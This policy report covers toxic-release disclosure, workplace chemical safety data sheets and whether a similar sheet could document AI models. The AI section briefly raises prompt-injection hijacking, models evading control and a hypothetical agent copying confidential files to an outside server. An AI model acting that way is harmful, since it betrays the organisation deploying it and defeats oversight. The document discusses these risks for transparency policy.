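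Places with many newspapers may differ in other ways from places with few, even within one county, so it is useful to study what happens when a newspaper closes. *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2021), a study of corporate misconduct in general, reports that after a closure, violations by local facilities of publicly listed companies rose by 1.1 per cent and penalties by 15.2 per cent. The researchers found no sign that a local economic decline explained the result. Their study covers lawbreaking, whereas most TRI releases are legal, but its findings make the press's influence on companies more plausible.

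### Regulators

State officials also learned about releases from the register, and they could do more about them than neighbours could. Bui divided the states into those that added nothing to the federal law, those that added measures such as technical advice, grants or extra reporting, and those that set a numerical target for cutting releases. The targets ranged from 10 to 70 per cent. Refineries in states that added only such measures were no cleaner, for their size, than refineries in states that added nothing. Once a state had adopted a target, its refineries released 10 to 14 pounds less a year for each barrel of daily capacity.

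That is a very large difference, given that the average refinery in the whole sample released less than 9 pounds per barrel of capacity. Refineries in the target-setting states had started out much dirtier, at 53 pounds against 32 in the states that added nothing, so they had more to cut. Bui adjusted for the starting level, but the evidence that there was an effect is more convincing than the estimate of its size.

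Ordinary air-pollution rules mattered too. In counties that fail national air-quality standards, regulators can require specific equipment and restrict expansion. Refineries in those counties released 2.6 pounds less of toxic chemicals per barrel of capacity than other refineries. The rules apply to pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, but the equipment seems to also catch some toxic chemicals. Refineries that spent more on operating air-pollution controls also had lower toxic air emissions, while spending on water-pollution controls had no such benefit.

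Bui concludes that the TRI most probably worked through state governments, which used the data to justify stricter regulation. The evidence that state targets for cutting releases worked is fairly strong, but the evidence that the TRI led states to adopt them is more circumstantial, although a state could hardly have set a percentage reduction without baseline figures. Bui's account fits a survey from the early 1990s, cited by Kraft and his co-authors, in which facilities most often gave regulatory compliance and employee health as their reasons for cutting releases.

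Some state agencies also made the data more useful. The register counts pounds, so a company can lower its total without making anyone safer. A plant that releases 10,000 pounds of a mild irritant and 100 pounds of a potent carcinogen can cut its total by about 20 per cent by eliminating 2,000 pounds of the irritant, which leaves the cancer risk unchanged. In *Information disclosure policy*, Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp (2010) compared states that simply passed on the raw figures with states that analysed them and published the results. Passing on the raw figures lowered the number of pounds released but had little effect on health risks, while processing the data reduced those risks significantly. Doshi and colleagues found that large firms similarly reduced their overall emissions but did not significantly reduce the most harmful ones.

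Measuring pollution directly may reduce it more than asking companies to report it. *The Value of Environmental Monitoring* (Ambrose and Chia, 2024) found that toxic emissions fell by 46.7 per cent in areas where the government opened a monitoring station. Some of that fall may have other causes, since officials do not choose the sites at random and monitors also make the law easier to enforce. But the fall is much larger than anyone has traced to publication alone.

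### Managers who had never measured their waste

The register may also have reduced pollution without any outsider reading the reports. A manager who had to add up a plant's chemical losses for the first time might notice that expensive solvent was evaporating, and fix the leak to save money.

The refinery data partly fit this explanation. Between 1987 and 1992, refineries bought more of three major groups of toxic materials but released less of them, so they wasted a smaller share. But if managers had mainly been discovering easy savings, the cleaner refineries should have become more productive. Bui found instead that a large cut in a refinery's releases went with a fall of about 1.2 per cent in productivity, measured as revenue divided by total cost.

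None of these studies tests the explanation directly. A test would need to establish what managers knew before they filed their first report. The law also limited how much they could learn, because it let them use estimates instead of taking new measurements.

### Better-controlled studies of safety disclosure

Studies of workplace safety avoid some of the problems that make the TRI so hard to judge. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US financial reform law, requires public companies that own mines to include injuries and safety citations in their annual and quarterly financial reports, as Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* explains. These records were already public, so the law only made them more visible to investors.

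Christensen, Floyd and colleagues found that citations and injuries each fell by about 11 per cent at mines whose owners had to make these disclosures, relative to mines whose owners did not. Woody reports in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that a working version of the study covered 151 companies and put the fall in injuries at 13 per cent. Productivity also fell, which suggests that the mines were doing something costly to improve safety. Investors seemed to notice the disclosures. According to an early abstract of this research, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, a company's value dropped by 0.39 per cent on average when it disclosed that inspectors had found an imminent danger at one of its mines.

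This is stronger evidence than any before-and-after comparison of TRI totals, because researchers had records from before the rule and a group of mines that it did not cover, and because government inspectors issued the citations. The two groups of owners may still have differed in other ways, since publicly traded companies tend to be larger.

Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) examines publicity aimed at individual employers. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency for workplace safety, began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff. Employers just above and just below the cutoff had broken the rules to much the same degree, but the agency generally publicised only those above it. Johnson could therefore compare how the peers of each group behaved afterwards. After a press release, other workplaces complied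 better and had fewer injuries. The agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement in compliance. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers worried mainly about how their workers would react.

Both cases differ from the TRI in the kind of facts that became public. A safety citation means an inspector found a violation, and most readers will understand that this is bad. A TRI report is the company's own estimate of a release that is usually legal, in pounds of a chemical that few readers have heard of. The safety studies show that disclosure can change what companies do, but each fact the TRI made public probably had a weaker effect.

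### How large was the effect?

No study isolates the TRI's effect on true releases across the country, but the evidence allows a rough estimate. If the national figures contained as much threshold error as the worst case in Massachusetts, the 43 per cent fall by 1999 would shrink to about 26 per cent. Errors in companies' own estimates add to the uncertainty. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared TRI reports with readings from nearby pollution monitors and found that the reported drops often differed in size from the measured ones, as Moulton and colleagues note. Some of the reported figures seemed to be based on rules of thumb. Disclosure can explain only part of the remaining fall, because the clean-air rules, the state targets and any decline already under way in 1987 also contributed.

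At the low end, Campa's estimate of the effect of newspapers is 3 per cent of total emissions. The improvement in mine safety, about 11 per cent, came from clearer disclosure about conduct that was already illegal. It therefore seems most plausible that the TRI directly cut actual releases by 3 to 15 per cent, though this is a judgement from indirect evidence and the real figure could lie outside that range. The indirect effect through state regulation may have been larger. The register quite likely reduced pollution somewhat, but it is very unlikely to have caused most of the reported fall.

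## How do workplace hazard rules work, and do they inform workers?

The Hazard Communication Standard is the federal right-to-know rule for people who handle chemicals at work. It requires makers and importers to tell their customers about a chemical's hazards, and each customer to inform its own workers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took this approach partly because it could never write a separate exposure limit for every dangerous substance. OSHA's *Hazard Communication in the 21st Century Workplace* (2004) estimates that the rule covers 650,000 products and more than 30 million workers.

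### How the federal rule displaced state laws

In 1970 Congress ordered the Labor Department to require labels or other warnings about workplace hazards, but the department took 13 years to issue a general rule. Its safety agency, OSHA, proposed one in January 1981, withdrew it four weeks later, and published the final version on 25 November 1983. By then Philadelphia, New Jersey and other places had passed their own laws.

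The federal rule covered only manufacturing. That sector had about 30 per cent of the country's jobs and, in 1976, about 48 per cent of its chemical injuries and illnesses, according to a 1989 law review article, *The Preemptive Effect of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act*. The rule therefore left out roughly half of the recorded harm. It also overrode state laws on the same subject. OSHA wanted to spare companies from having to follow many different laws, and estimated that a single national rule would save $1 billion over 40 years.

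Unions, several states and the consumer group Public Citizen challenged the rule in the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, in *United Steelworkers of America v. Auchter* (1985). The court had to decide whether the rule was a safety "standard" or a "regulation" about keeping records and informing workers. A standard would displace state law unless OSHA had approved the state's own workplace safety plan, while a regulation would probably leave the state laws in place. New York argued that a duty to communicate could not be a standard because it did not reduce anyone's exposure. The court disagreed, reasoning that workers who don't know what they are handling are more likely to be hurt, so their ignorance is itself a hazard that a standard can reduce.

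The federal rule therefore displaced state worker laws in manufacturing, although the court acknowledged that these were "in several respects stricter". The court also remarked that Congress, which had wanted a federal minimum for safety, had arguably not intended to save companies from multiple state laws. But it did not have to decide that point because it had classified the rule as a standard.

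The unions did better on coverage. The Third Circuit told OSHA to extend the rule to other industries unless it could explain why this was not feasible, and narrowed the protection for trade secrets. In August 1987 OSHA extended the rule to every employer whose workers were exposed to hazardous chemicals. This covered millions more workers but displaced state worker laws outside manufacturing.

In *New Jersey State Chamber of Commerce v. Hughey* (1985), the same court held that New Jersey could no longer make manufacturers complete its surveys of workplace hazards, but could still require surveys of environmental hazards and keep its own list of dangerous substances. A year later the court upheld most of Pennsylvania's similar law, striking down only the sections on training and educating workers. Pennsylvania had put workplace and environmental hazards on one list, so it could argue that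 most of its requirements protected the public as well as workers.

Whether workers gained overall from the federal rule depended on where they lived. In 1989 nine states had no worker right-to-know law, so the rule could only help workers there. Seven states, including California and Michigan, had stricter requirements under OSHA-approved plans. Workers in states with strong laws but no approved plan were worse off. EPCRA, by contrast, expressly left state community right-to-know laws in force.

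### One chemical, from the maker to the worker

The paint factory described earlier buys toluene, a solvent. The toluene's maker has to classify its hazards before selling it. The main test for a flammable liquid is its flash point, the lowest temperature at which it gives off enough vapour to ignite. A liquid with a flash point below 23°C is in Category 1 if it starts to boil at 35°C or less, and in Category 2 if it starts to boil at a higher temperature. Toluene has a flash point of about 4°C and boils at 111°C, so it is in Category 2. Xylene, with a flash point of about 27°C, is in Category 3. The maker classifies toluene's health hazards in the same way, using separate criteria that also specify how much evidence is enough.

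The classification determines most of what goes on the label. A signal word indicates how severe the hazard is, a pictogram shows its general type, and a hazard statement describes it in a fixed phrase. Toluene's Category 2 fire hazard requires the signal word "Danger", a pictogram of a flame and the hazard statement "Highly flammable liquid and vapor". Xylene's fire hazard requires the same pictogram but the weaker signal word "Warning", and its hazard statement leaves out "highly". Toluene's label must also warn, among other things, that it may cause drowsiness and may harm an unborn child. Other phrases on the label describe what precautions to take.

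The safety data sheet repeats the label's warnings and gives more detail. OSHA's *Safety Data Sheets (Mandatory)* sets out the sheet's 16 sections, which fall into six groups.

| Sections | What they cover | Example for toluene |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The product, its hazards and its ingredients | "Danger", with an emergency phone number |
| 4–6 | First aid, fires and spills | Do not make someone who has swallowed it vomit |
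| 7–8 | Handling, storage, exposure limits and protective equipment | OSHA's limit of 200 parts per million, and the limit of 20 that a professional body recommends |
| 9–11 | Physical properties, reactivity and toxicology | Flash point of about 4°C |
| 12–15 | Environmental effects, disposal, transport and other regulations | OSHA does not require these sections |
| 16 | Date of the latest revision | |

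If the maker finds no relevant information for an item in a required section of the safety data sheet, it has to say so on the sheet. Readers can then distinguish a chemical that tests have found harmless from one that nobody has tested. The maker has three months to add any significant new information it learns about the hazards.

The factory must keep the sheet where workers can reach it during their shifts and keep the label on the drum. It must also teach workers how to detect a leak, protect themselves and find the sheets. The training has to cover the risk as well, because the label describes only the hazard and its author has never seen the workplace.

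The factory becomes a chemical manufacturer itself when it mixes toluene into paint. It has to classify the paint, write a new safety data sheet and send it to customers such as car repair shops, where the process starts again. An error by the toluene's maker can therefore reach workers several companies away.

### Why the format and criteria are fixed

The 1983 rule specified what information a safety data sheet must contain but let companies choose the layout and wording, because many already had sheets and did not want to rewrite them. As a result, workers got different descriptions of the same danger from different suppliers. Two-page sheets were once common, but by 2004 most had at least four pages. The sheets had to serve doctors, safety engineers and fire departments as well as workers, and companies feared lawsuits for failing to warn.

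An industry committee developed a voluntary 16-section format for safety data sheets in the 1990s. The United Nations adopted a very similar format in December 2002 as part of the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), a set of common criteria, labels and data sheets that countries can write into their own laws. OSHA wrote the GHS into its rules in March 2012.

A fixed format makes a long document usable, because a firefighter can go straight to Section 5 without reading the rest. It also makes gaps easier to spot. Fixed criteria matter even more, because two companies with the same test results should reach the same classification. EPA compared four data sheets for the insecticide azinphos-methyl with a government database and found substantial differences in the information on fire, reactivity and the degree of hazard. Even if the sheets had been shorter, a firefighter would not have known which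 one to believe.

Length is still a drawback. A German article, *Risk communication for protection against hazardous substances in the workplace*, reports that European rules improved the data in the sheets but also made them much longer, and calls for a return to essentials. The American rule addresses this partly by keeping the label brief. When OSHA wrote the rule, communication research suggested that the more information a label contains, the less likely people are to read it.

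OSHA revised the rule again in May 2024 to follow the seventh edition of the GHS. It changed the criteria for some hazards, such as flammable gases and aerosols, and clarified how to label small containers. In January 2026 OSHA postponed the compliance deadlines by four months. According to its *Inspection Procedures for the Hazard Communication Standard (HCS 2024)* (2026), makers and importers had until 19 May 2026 to comply for single substances, and have until 19 November 2027 for mixtures. Employers had until 20 November 2026 to update their labels and training for substances, and have until 19 May 2028 for mixtures. Until the relevant deadline, a company may follow the 2012 version, the 2024 version or both.

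### Are the data sheets accurate?

OSHA does not check data sheets before companies send them out, and the rule sets no qualifications for the people who write them. In *Assessment of the accuracy of material safety data sheets*, Kolp, Williams and Burtan (1995) had an occupational physician and an industrial hygienist compare 150 sheets with standard reference works. First aid advice was complete and correct on 76 per cent of the sheets, but only 47 per cent described the right protective equipment, 47 per cent listed all the relevant exposure limits and 37 per cent gave accurate health effects. Only 11 per cent were accurate in all four areas. The reviewers applied a strict test, though, and judged only 10 per cent of the sheets inaccurate overall. Newer sheets also seemed better than older ones.

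Other early studies found that companies left out serious and well-known effects. Of 678 sheets for lead and for a group of solvents called ethylene glycol ethers, 62 per cent did not mention harm to the reproductive system. Only half of 30 manufacturers of toluene diisocyanate, which causes asthma, listed asthma on their sheets. OSHA objected to how the asthma study counted errors, because some of the other sheets referred to "respiratory sensitization", which meets the legal requirement but which a worker with a tight chest might not recognise.

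*Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets* (Nicol et al., 2008) reviewed 24 studies from a period of more than 15 years. Most of the studies of accuracy found sheets that omitted some of the product's chemicals, and the missing ingredients included known carcinogens.

The GHS has not eliminated these errors. The BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups, worked with the software company Clearya to check 655 sheets for 34 chemicals. BlueGreen Alliance's *The Study* reports that 30 per cent had inaccurate hazard warnings. Of the sheets for carcinogens, 15 per cent did not mention cancer in the hazard section. One sheet for vinyl chloride, a known human carcinogen, warned only of irritation.

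The BlueGreen Alliance campaigns on chemical safety, and its sample was not random. But it chose chemicals that at least three authorities had classified as having the same hazard, so scientific uncertainty is a poor excuse for the missing warnings. In a separate sample from three large producers, 3M, BASF and Covestro, 7 of 30 safety data sheets for chemicals that harm reproduction did not give that warning, so the inexperience of small companies cannot explain all the omissions either.

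European sheets omitted reproductive harm in 10 per cent of cases, against 22 per cent for American ones. A plausible reason, which the study did not test, is that the European Union publishes classifications that every supplier must use for many of the most dangerous substances, whereas American companies apply the criteria themselves. This suggests that mandatory classifications could reduce omissions, since fixed criteria don't help if a company applies them carelessly and nobody checks.

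Sheets for new materials may be even worse. *NanoSafe III*, a guide to laboratory safety, cites a check of 67 sheets for commercial nanomaterials after the 2012 revision. The check found 36 per cent unreliable and another 36 per cent only partly reliable. Suppliers often copy the sheet for the ordinary form of a material, even though very small particles can behave differently.

### Do workers understand and use them?

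OSHA commissioned a study in 1991 in which 91 workers each read four data sheets and answered questions with the sheets in front of them. On average they understood about two-thirds of the health and safety information. They did best with simple instructions, such as what to do in a fire, and worst with effects on particular organs. They also had trouble telling immediate effects from those that develop over years, which people are least likely to discover for themselves.

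Eighteen of the workers also read an international safety card, a shorter document made up of standard phrases. Their average score on the card was 6 to 23 per cent higher than the averages for the four data sheets. The group was small, and the result does not show whether the card's shorter length or its standard phrases helped.

The 16-section format seems to have made safety data sheets easier to navigate but not easier to read. In *Safety Data Sheets as a Hazard Communication Tool*, Ho and Tenkate (2024) assessed 45 Canadian sheets written after Canada adopted the GHS. They gave 98 per cent the top rating for headings that guide the reader. But the text required about 10 to 14 years of schooling, depending on the readability formula, and 87 per cent of the sheets were "not suitable" for people with low literacy. The researchers did not question any workers, and they used a checklist designed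 for patient leaflets, which is a harsh test for a technical document. When they adapted the checklist to data sheets, the average score rose but stayed in the lowest band.

Pictograms are meant to help people who struggle with text, but many workers have to learn what they mean. *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* describes a South African study in which 81 per cent of workers understood the skull and crossbones and 61 per cent understood the symbol for flammable. Of the other ten symbols, only the one for explosives was understood by more than half of the workers.

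OSHA responds to such findings by saying that much of the data sheet is meant as a reference for safety professionals, not workers. It relies on labels and training to inform everyone else. This approach is reasonable only if employers provide the training. A national survey published in 1991 by the General Accounting Office, Congress's investigative agency, found that 52 per cent of employers were not complying with the rule and that many small employers were barely aware of it. Almost 80 per cent of the small employers that did comply had some difficulty with training.

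The same survey contains the best evidence that the sheets change what happens at work. Almost 30 per cent of employers said they had replaced a hazardous chemical with a safer one because of information on a data sheet. This figure is self-reported, so the true one may be lower. But switching to a safer chemical also protects workers who never read the sheets. Nicol and colleagues found that workers' use of the sheets was low wherever researchers had studied it.

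### Has the rule prevented injuries?

The evidence on injuries is much weaker than the evidence on accuracy or comprehension. OSHA's 2004 review, written after the rule had been in place for 20 years, does not estimate how many injuries the rule had prevented. Such an estimate would be hard to make. Cancers can take decades to appear, and doctors often cannot tell whether work caused them. Burns and poisonings are easier to count, but after 1987 the rule covered almost every workplace, which left few uncovered ones for comparison.

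Accident reports show how a bad safety data sheet can contribute to a death, but not how often good sheets prevent one. At a packaging plant in West Helena, Arkansas, firefighters read the data sheet for a smouldering pesticide, but the sheet did not mention that the pesticide could explode. Three of them died when they approached the building. In another case, a university researcher handling dimethylmercury wore latex gloves, as the data sheet advised. A few drops went through the glove almost instantly, and she died ten months later. No rule required anyone to test whether the gloves would stop the chemical.

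Even an accurate data sheet may not be enough to protect workers. At a paper mill in Pennington, Alabama, sodium hydrosulfide drained into a sewer containing sulphuric acid, and the chemicals formed a cloud of hydrogen sulphide that killed two construction workers. The manufacturer's data sheet had warned that acid would produce this gas and advised keeping large spills out of sewers. But the mill did not require detailed training on hydrogen sulphide for people working in the area, and the contractors did not know enough to recognise the danger.

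## Could a safety data sheet work for AI models?

AI developers already publish documents that give some of the information a safety data sheet would. They describe a model, the dangers the developer tested for and the precautions it took. But the documents have no common format, so readers cannot easily compare models from different companies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting a template for them, and the European Union has had a form since 2025.

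### Model cards and system cards

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets", modelled on the sheets that describe the characteristics of electronic components. Soon afterwards Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed model cards, short documents describing what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. They were worried about models that performed well on average but badly for some groups, such as women with dark skin. In March 2023 OpenAI published a "system card" for GPT-4, which also covered dangerous uses and the safeguards against them. Frontier AI laws have since required developers to publish some of this information in transparency reports.

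System cards have become very long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, has 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. In 2004, most American safety data sheets had four or more pages.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card for the November version. The card starts with a summary of the training, then reports tests for biological threats and dangerous autonomous behaviour, including an assessment by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Later chapters cover cyberattacks, safeguards, and the model's safety when it acts as an agent, including whether attackers can hijack it by hiding instructions in the text it reads. The card also assesses the model's welfare.

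Even in 319 pages, Anthropic did not disclose Fable 5's size, architecture, training data or training methods, as the education company DeepLearning.AI notes in its article *Behold Mythos!*.

### NIST's template

In July 2026, NIST published the first full draft of its template as AI 300-1, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). The draft divides the description of a model into eight "root fields". A basic template lists only these fields and leaves most of them optional. A "default profile" adds detailed subfields and calls for more information.

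| Root field | What it describes | Basic template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Which model this is | Required | Required |
| Intended use | The tasks it was designed for | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Licence and terms | Optional | Required if outsiders can use the model under specific terms, otherwise recommended |
| Design | Architecture, inputs and outputs | Optional | Recommended |
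| Training | Data and methods | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Test results and risk analyses | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Updates, incidents and retirement | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | The policies the developer followed | Recommended | Recommended |

A document conforms to the basic template if it identifies the model and puts any other information under the right headings. The default profile also requires a short description of the model and a version number for the document. A developer could meet either standard without publishing any test results.

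The default profile recommends filling in the risk analysis subfield for a model only if someone has already publicly documented harm and traced it to that model or a similar one. For datasets, the same condition makes the analysis mandatory. Most large language models probably meet the condition, because people have documented lesser harms from them. But a model with a new kind of danger might not meet it until somebody had been hurt.

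NIST's template also lacks the data sheet's rule that a maker must say when it has found no information for a required item. A developer can leave out an optional or recommended field, and a reader then cannot tell whether the developer ran no tests or withheld the results.

The standard would be voluntary, and the draft uses "shall" only to define what a company must do if it claims to conform. NIST plans to submit the finished text to the American committee that contributes to international AI standards, and other members could then change it. Comments closed on 16 September, but the next revision, which NIST calls "possibly final", had not appeared by early December. It may appear under a different name, because NIST has started to label some of its AI reports "SI", for super intelligence, as in a NIST (2026) bulletin about a draft on attacks.

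AI 300-1 covers only the model, which it defines as the architecture and parameters. It excludes the complete system that people use, with its software and tools, and guardrail classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous inputs or outputs. NIST says there is too little research on documenting whole systems and that it found no principled way to include only some components. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), an earlier version, acknowledged substantial interest in documenting systems. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, asked for clearer guidance on this, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

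The template has a place to describe how a developer trained a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, but not for a classifier that blocks the same requests from outside the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A sheet that covered only the model would be much the same for both, even though the safeguards are the main reason Anthropic can offer Fable to the public.

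Developers may add their own root fields, so Anthropic could still describe its safeguards. Anyone may also write a new profile that adds fields and makes optional ones compulsory. A profile for frontier models that required test results and a description of safeguards would probably be the easiest way to make AI 300-1 more like a safety data sheet.

### The European form and its readers

The EU's *Model Documentation Form* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The developer xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

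The form is much shorter than a system card. The recommended length is 20 words for the model's architecture, 200 for its intended uses and 400 for how the developer trained it. Other rows cover the data, computing power and energy. Each row shows whether it is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or "downstream providers", the companies that build products on the model. The developer of a model with 73 billion parameters would report that number to the AI Office but tell a downstream provider only that it is between 50 and 100 billion.

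Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), developers must give downstream providers the rows of the form meant for them without waiting for a request, and must normally answer further questions within 14 days. Authorities must request the information, explain why they want it, and ask only for what they strictly need. The public has no right to see the form, and the code only encourages developers to consider publishing some of it. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* argues that many more people need access.

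The form has no row for a model's hazards or safety test results. The code covers severe risks in a separate chapter on safety and security, which applies only to the most advanced models. A downstream provider could therefore learn from a complete form what inputs a model accepts, what hardware it needs and what uses its developer prohibits, but not whether the model can help someone attack a power grid.

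### A data sheet for a model

The table below matches the 16 sections of a safety data sheet to the nearest fields in NIST's default profile.

| Data-sheet sections | Nearest NIST field | What a developer could write | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Product and supplier | Identifying descriptors, intended use | Name, version, suitable uses, contact | Good, but the contact is for questions, not emergencies |
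| 2: Hazards | Risk and impact analyses | Whether the model can give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, or evade control | No hazard classes or signal words |
| 3: Ingredients | Design, training | Architecture, data sources, parent models | Fields exist, but developers may keep the details secret |
| 4–6: First aid, fires, spills | Incident reports | How to cut off the model's access, which records to keep, whom to call | No real counterpart: the field covers past incidents |
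| 7–8: Handling, exposure limits, protection | Limitations, out-of-scope use | Which tools to withhold, which filters to run, when a person must approve an action | No exposure limits, and external safeguards are out of scope |
| 9–11: Properties, reactivity, toxicology | Evaluation | Test methods and results, including behaviour under attack | Partial, because developers choose their own tests |
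| 12–15: Environment, disposal, transport, regulation | Decommissioning procedures, licence, compliance | Retirement plan, terms of use, applicable laws | Partial: the EU form also asks about energy |
| 16: Revision date | Document version, change log | What changed and when | Good |

The clerical sections of a safety data sheet transfer easily to AI models. The gaps are in the sections on how dangerous something is, how people can protect themselves and what to do when something goes wrong.

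Section 3, the ingredients list, is less informative about a model than about a chemical, even when the developer fills it in. A toxicologist who sees toluene on the list can look up its effects in a reference work, but there is no reference work for looking up what a model will be able to do after training on a given collection of text.

The emergency sections would be useful. Suppose a company's AI agent starts copying confidential files to an outside server. Staff would need to know how to revoke its access without destroying the evidence, and whether the developer can stop it remotely. A developer could write some of this today, but general advice on handling AI incidents is still unsettled. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on the subject in May 2026. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), they discussed gaps in preparedness, and the remaining work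 includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A model's description can go out of date in days, whereas toluene's flash point, about 4°C, doesn't change over time or between sellers. Anthropic published the Fable 5 card on 9 June and corrected it on 11 June. Some corrections were minor, but Anthropic had also replaced one of the safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the new safeguard hands certain requests to a different model.

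Developers also release new versions quickly. Anthropic released version 5.1 at the start of September and 5.2 on 9 November, each less than three months after the one before. An AI developer that took the three months OSHA allows for updating a data sheet might replace the model before finishing the update.

A model's capabilities also depend on how people use it. Suppose a model finds a way into a computer system in 5 per cent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who runs it 50 times has a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>) of at least one success. A developer could truthfully report either figure, and better tools could raise both.

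One defence of NIST's narrow scope is that chemical labels also describe only the hazard and leave the employer to assess exposure. By analogy, a model's sheet would describe its abilities, and each company that deployed it would assess its own tools and safeguards. This is reasonable for a model that anyone can download, but it works much less well for one that runs on its developer's computers, because the developer operates many of the safeguards and customers cannot inspect them.

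The hardest problem is defining hazard classes. Standard measurements put toluene in Category 2 for flammability, but AI models have no equivalent classification. System cards often compare a model with the same company's earlier ones. In the September card, for example, Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 meet or exceed the cybersecurity performance of Mythos 5. That helps readers who know how dangerous Mythos 5 was, but it does not place either model on a scale that includes other companies' models.

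An uplift test is one possible basis for assigning a hazard class. Researchers ask people to attempt a task with and without the model, and compare how many succeed. If 16 of 40 people succeed with the model and 10 of another 40 succeed without it, the model appears to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −5 to 35. That result is consistent with the model giving no help or a great deal, so it could not settle the model's hazard class. A larger trial would narrow the range, but it would take longer, and developers replace their models every few months.

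There is also no agreed way to run such tests. In November 2026 NIST was still asking for comments on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Another NIST draft encourages organisations to design their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). That may give each organisation better tests, but it makes results harder to compare. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

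### Fields first, classes later

Developers could adopt standard fields now and add hazard classes when the science is good enough. Chemical data sheets developed in roughly this order, as they had a standard format well before OSHA adopted common classification criteria. NIST suggested a similar sequence for AI in its outline, with templates first and possibly a second standard with detailed instructions for filling them in.

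*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulation of frontier AI begin mostly with high-level principles and become more specific over time, because the risks are poorly understood and specific rules quickly become outdated. But it also calls for regulators and third parties to watch closely how developers apply the principles, and for governments to build up expertise urgently, neither of which a voluntary template provides.

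While chemical suppliers lacked common criteria, they described the same chemical's hazards differently. Data sheets for AI models could be just as inconsistent, even with identical headings, and the shared format might make them look more comparable than they are.

Fields would still be useful if developers had to explain any they left blank. For each major danger, a developer could be required to enter "not tested", "tested, result withheld" or a result with the method and date. This would not need hazard classes, and it would let a reader see in a minute that one company had tested whether its model could help with biological weapons and another had not. Finding that out now may mean searching hundreds of pages. Developers could keep the long system card as a reference document to accompany the short sheet. Amironesei and Dunietz similarly advise developers to consider separate versions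 for different audiences.

The software industry might accept this more readily than full publication. BSA (2025), a trade group, asked NIST for a tiered approach to documentation and better protection for proprietary information.

### Who would read it?

The most likely reader of a model's safety data sheet is someone at a company that builds products on the model. For example, a firm might sell hospitals appointment software built on another company's model. Its security staff need to know how often hidden instructions can hijack the model, which filters the developer runs, and which ones they must add themselves. They can deny the model access to patient records or choose a different model. A good sheet might influence these choices, just as data sheets for chemicals have led some employers to switch to safer ones.

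The hospital is further down the chain, like the car repair shop that buys paint containing toluene. It needs a sheet for the appointment software, since the original developer does not know what the firm has added or removed. A paint factory has to classify the hazards of its finished paint, but under the European code, a company that modifies a model has to document only the modification. That saves work, but a small amount of further training can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, so a short note about the change may reveal little about how dangerous the modified model is.

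A downstream company can do much less about catastrophic misuse, because an attacker may use the developer's own app, or download a model and run it privately. In either case, no hospital or software firm is there to read the sheet and take precautions. Regulators, outside experts and the developer itself could still act on the sheet.

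## How does California's Proposition 65 work, and what has it changed?

California's voters passed Proposition 65, officially the Safe Drinking Water and Toxic Enforcement Act, in the same year that Congress passed EPCRA. The law requires warnings about listed chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm, and it forbids businesses to discharge those chemicals into drinking water. In written testimony to the state legislature, Claudia Polsky explains that nearly all the enforcement has concerned warnings (*Proposition 65*, 2017). Polsky supports the law and used to enforce it for the state's Attorney General. The law's original supporters expected other states, and eventually Congress, to copy it, but it never became national law.

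### The list and the duty to warn

California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) keeps the list. A chemical goes on it automatically when another authoritative body has identified it as a carcinogen or a reproductive toxicant, or after a committee of the state's experts has reviewed the evidence. *Establishing Proposition 65 Safe Harbor Levels for Estragole and Methyleugenol in Cosmetics* gives the total as 879 entries in August 2026. The law does not cover chemicals that cause only asthma, rashes or nerve damage. Companies sometimes challenge a listing in court. Bisphenol A (BPA), an ingredient of some plastics and can linings, went on the list in 2013, came off after a court case and returned in 2015.

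Businesses have 12 months after California lists a chemical to start warning people. The warning must be "clear and reasonable", meaning people can understand it and will probably see it before they are exposed. It can be on a label, a shelf or a wall. Polsky mentions manufacturers who tried dark yellow type on a light yellow label.

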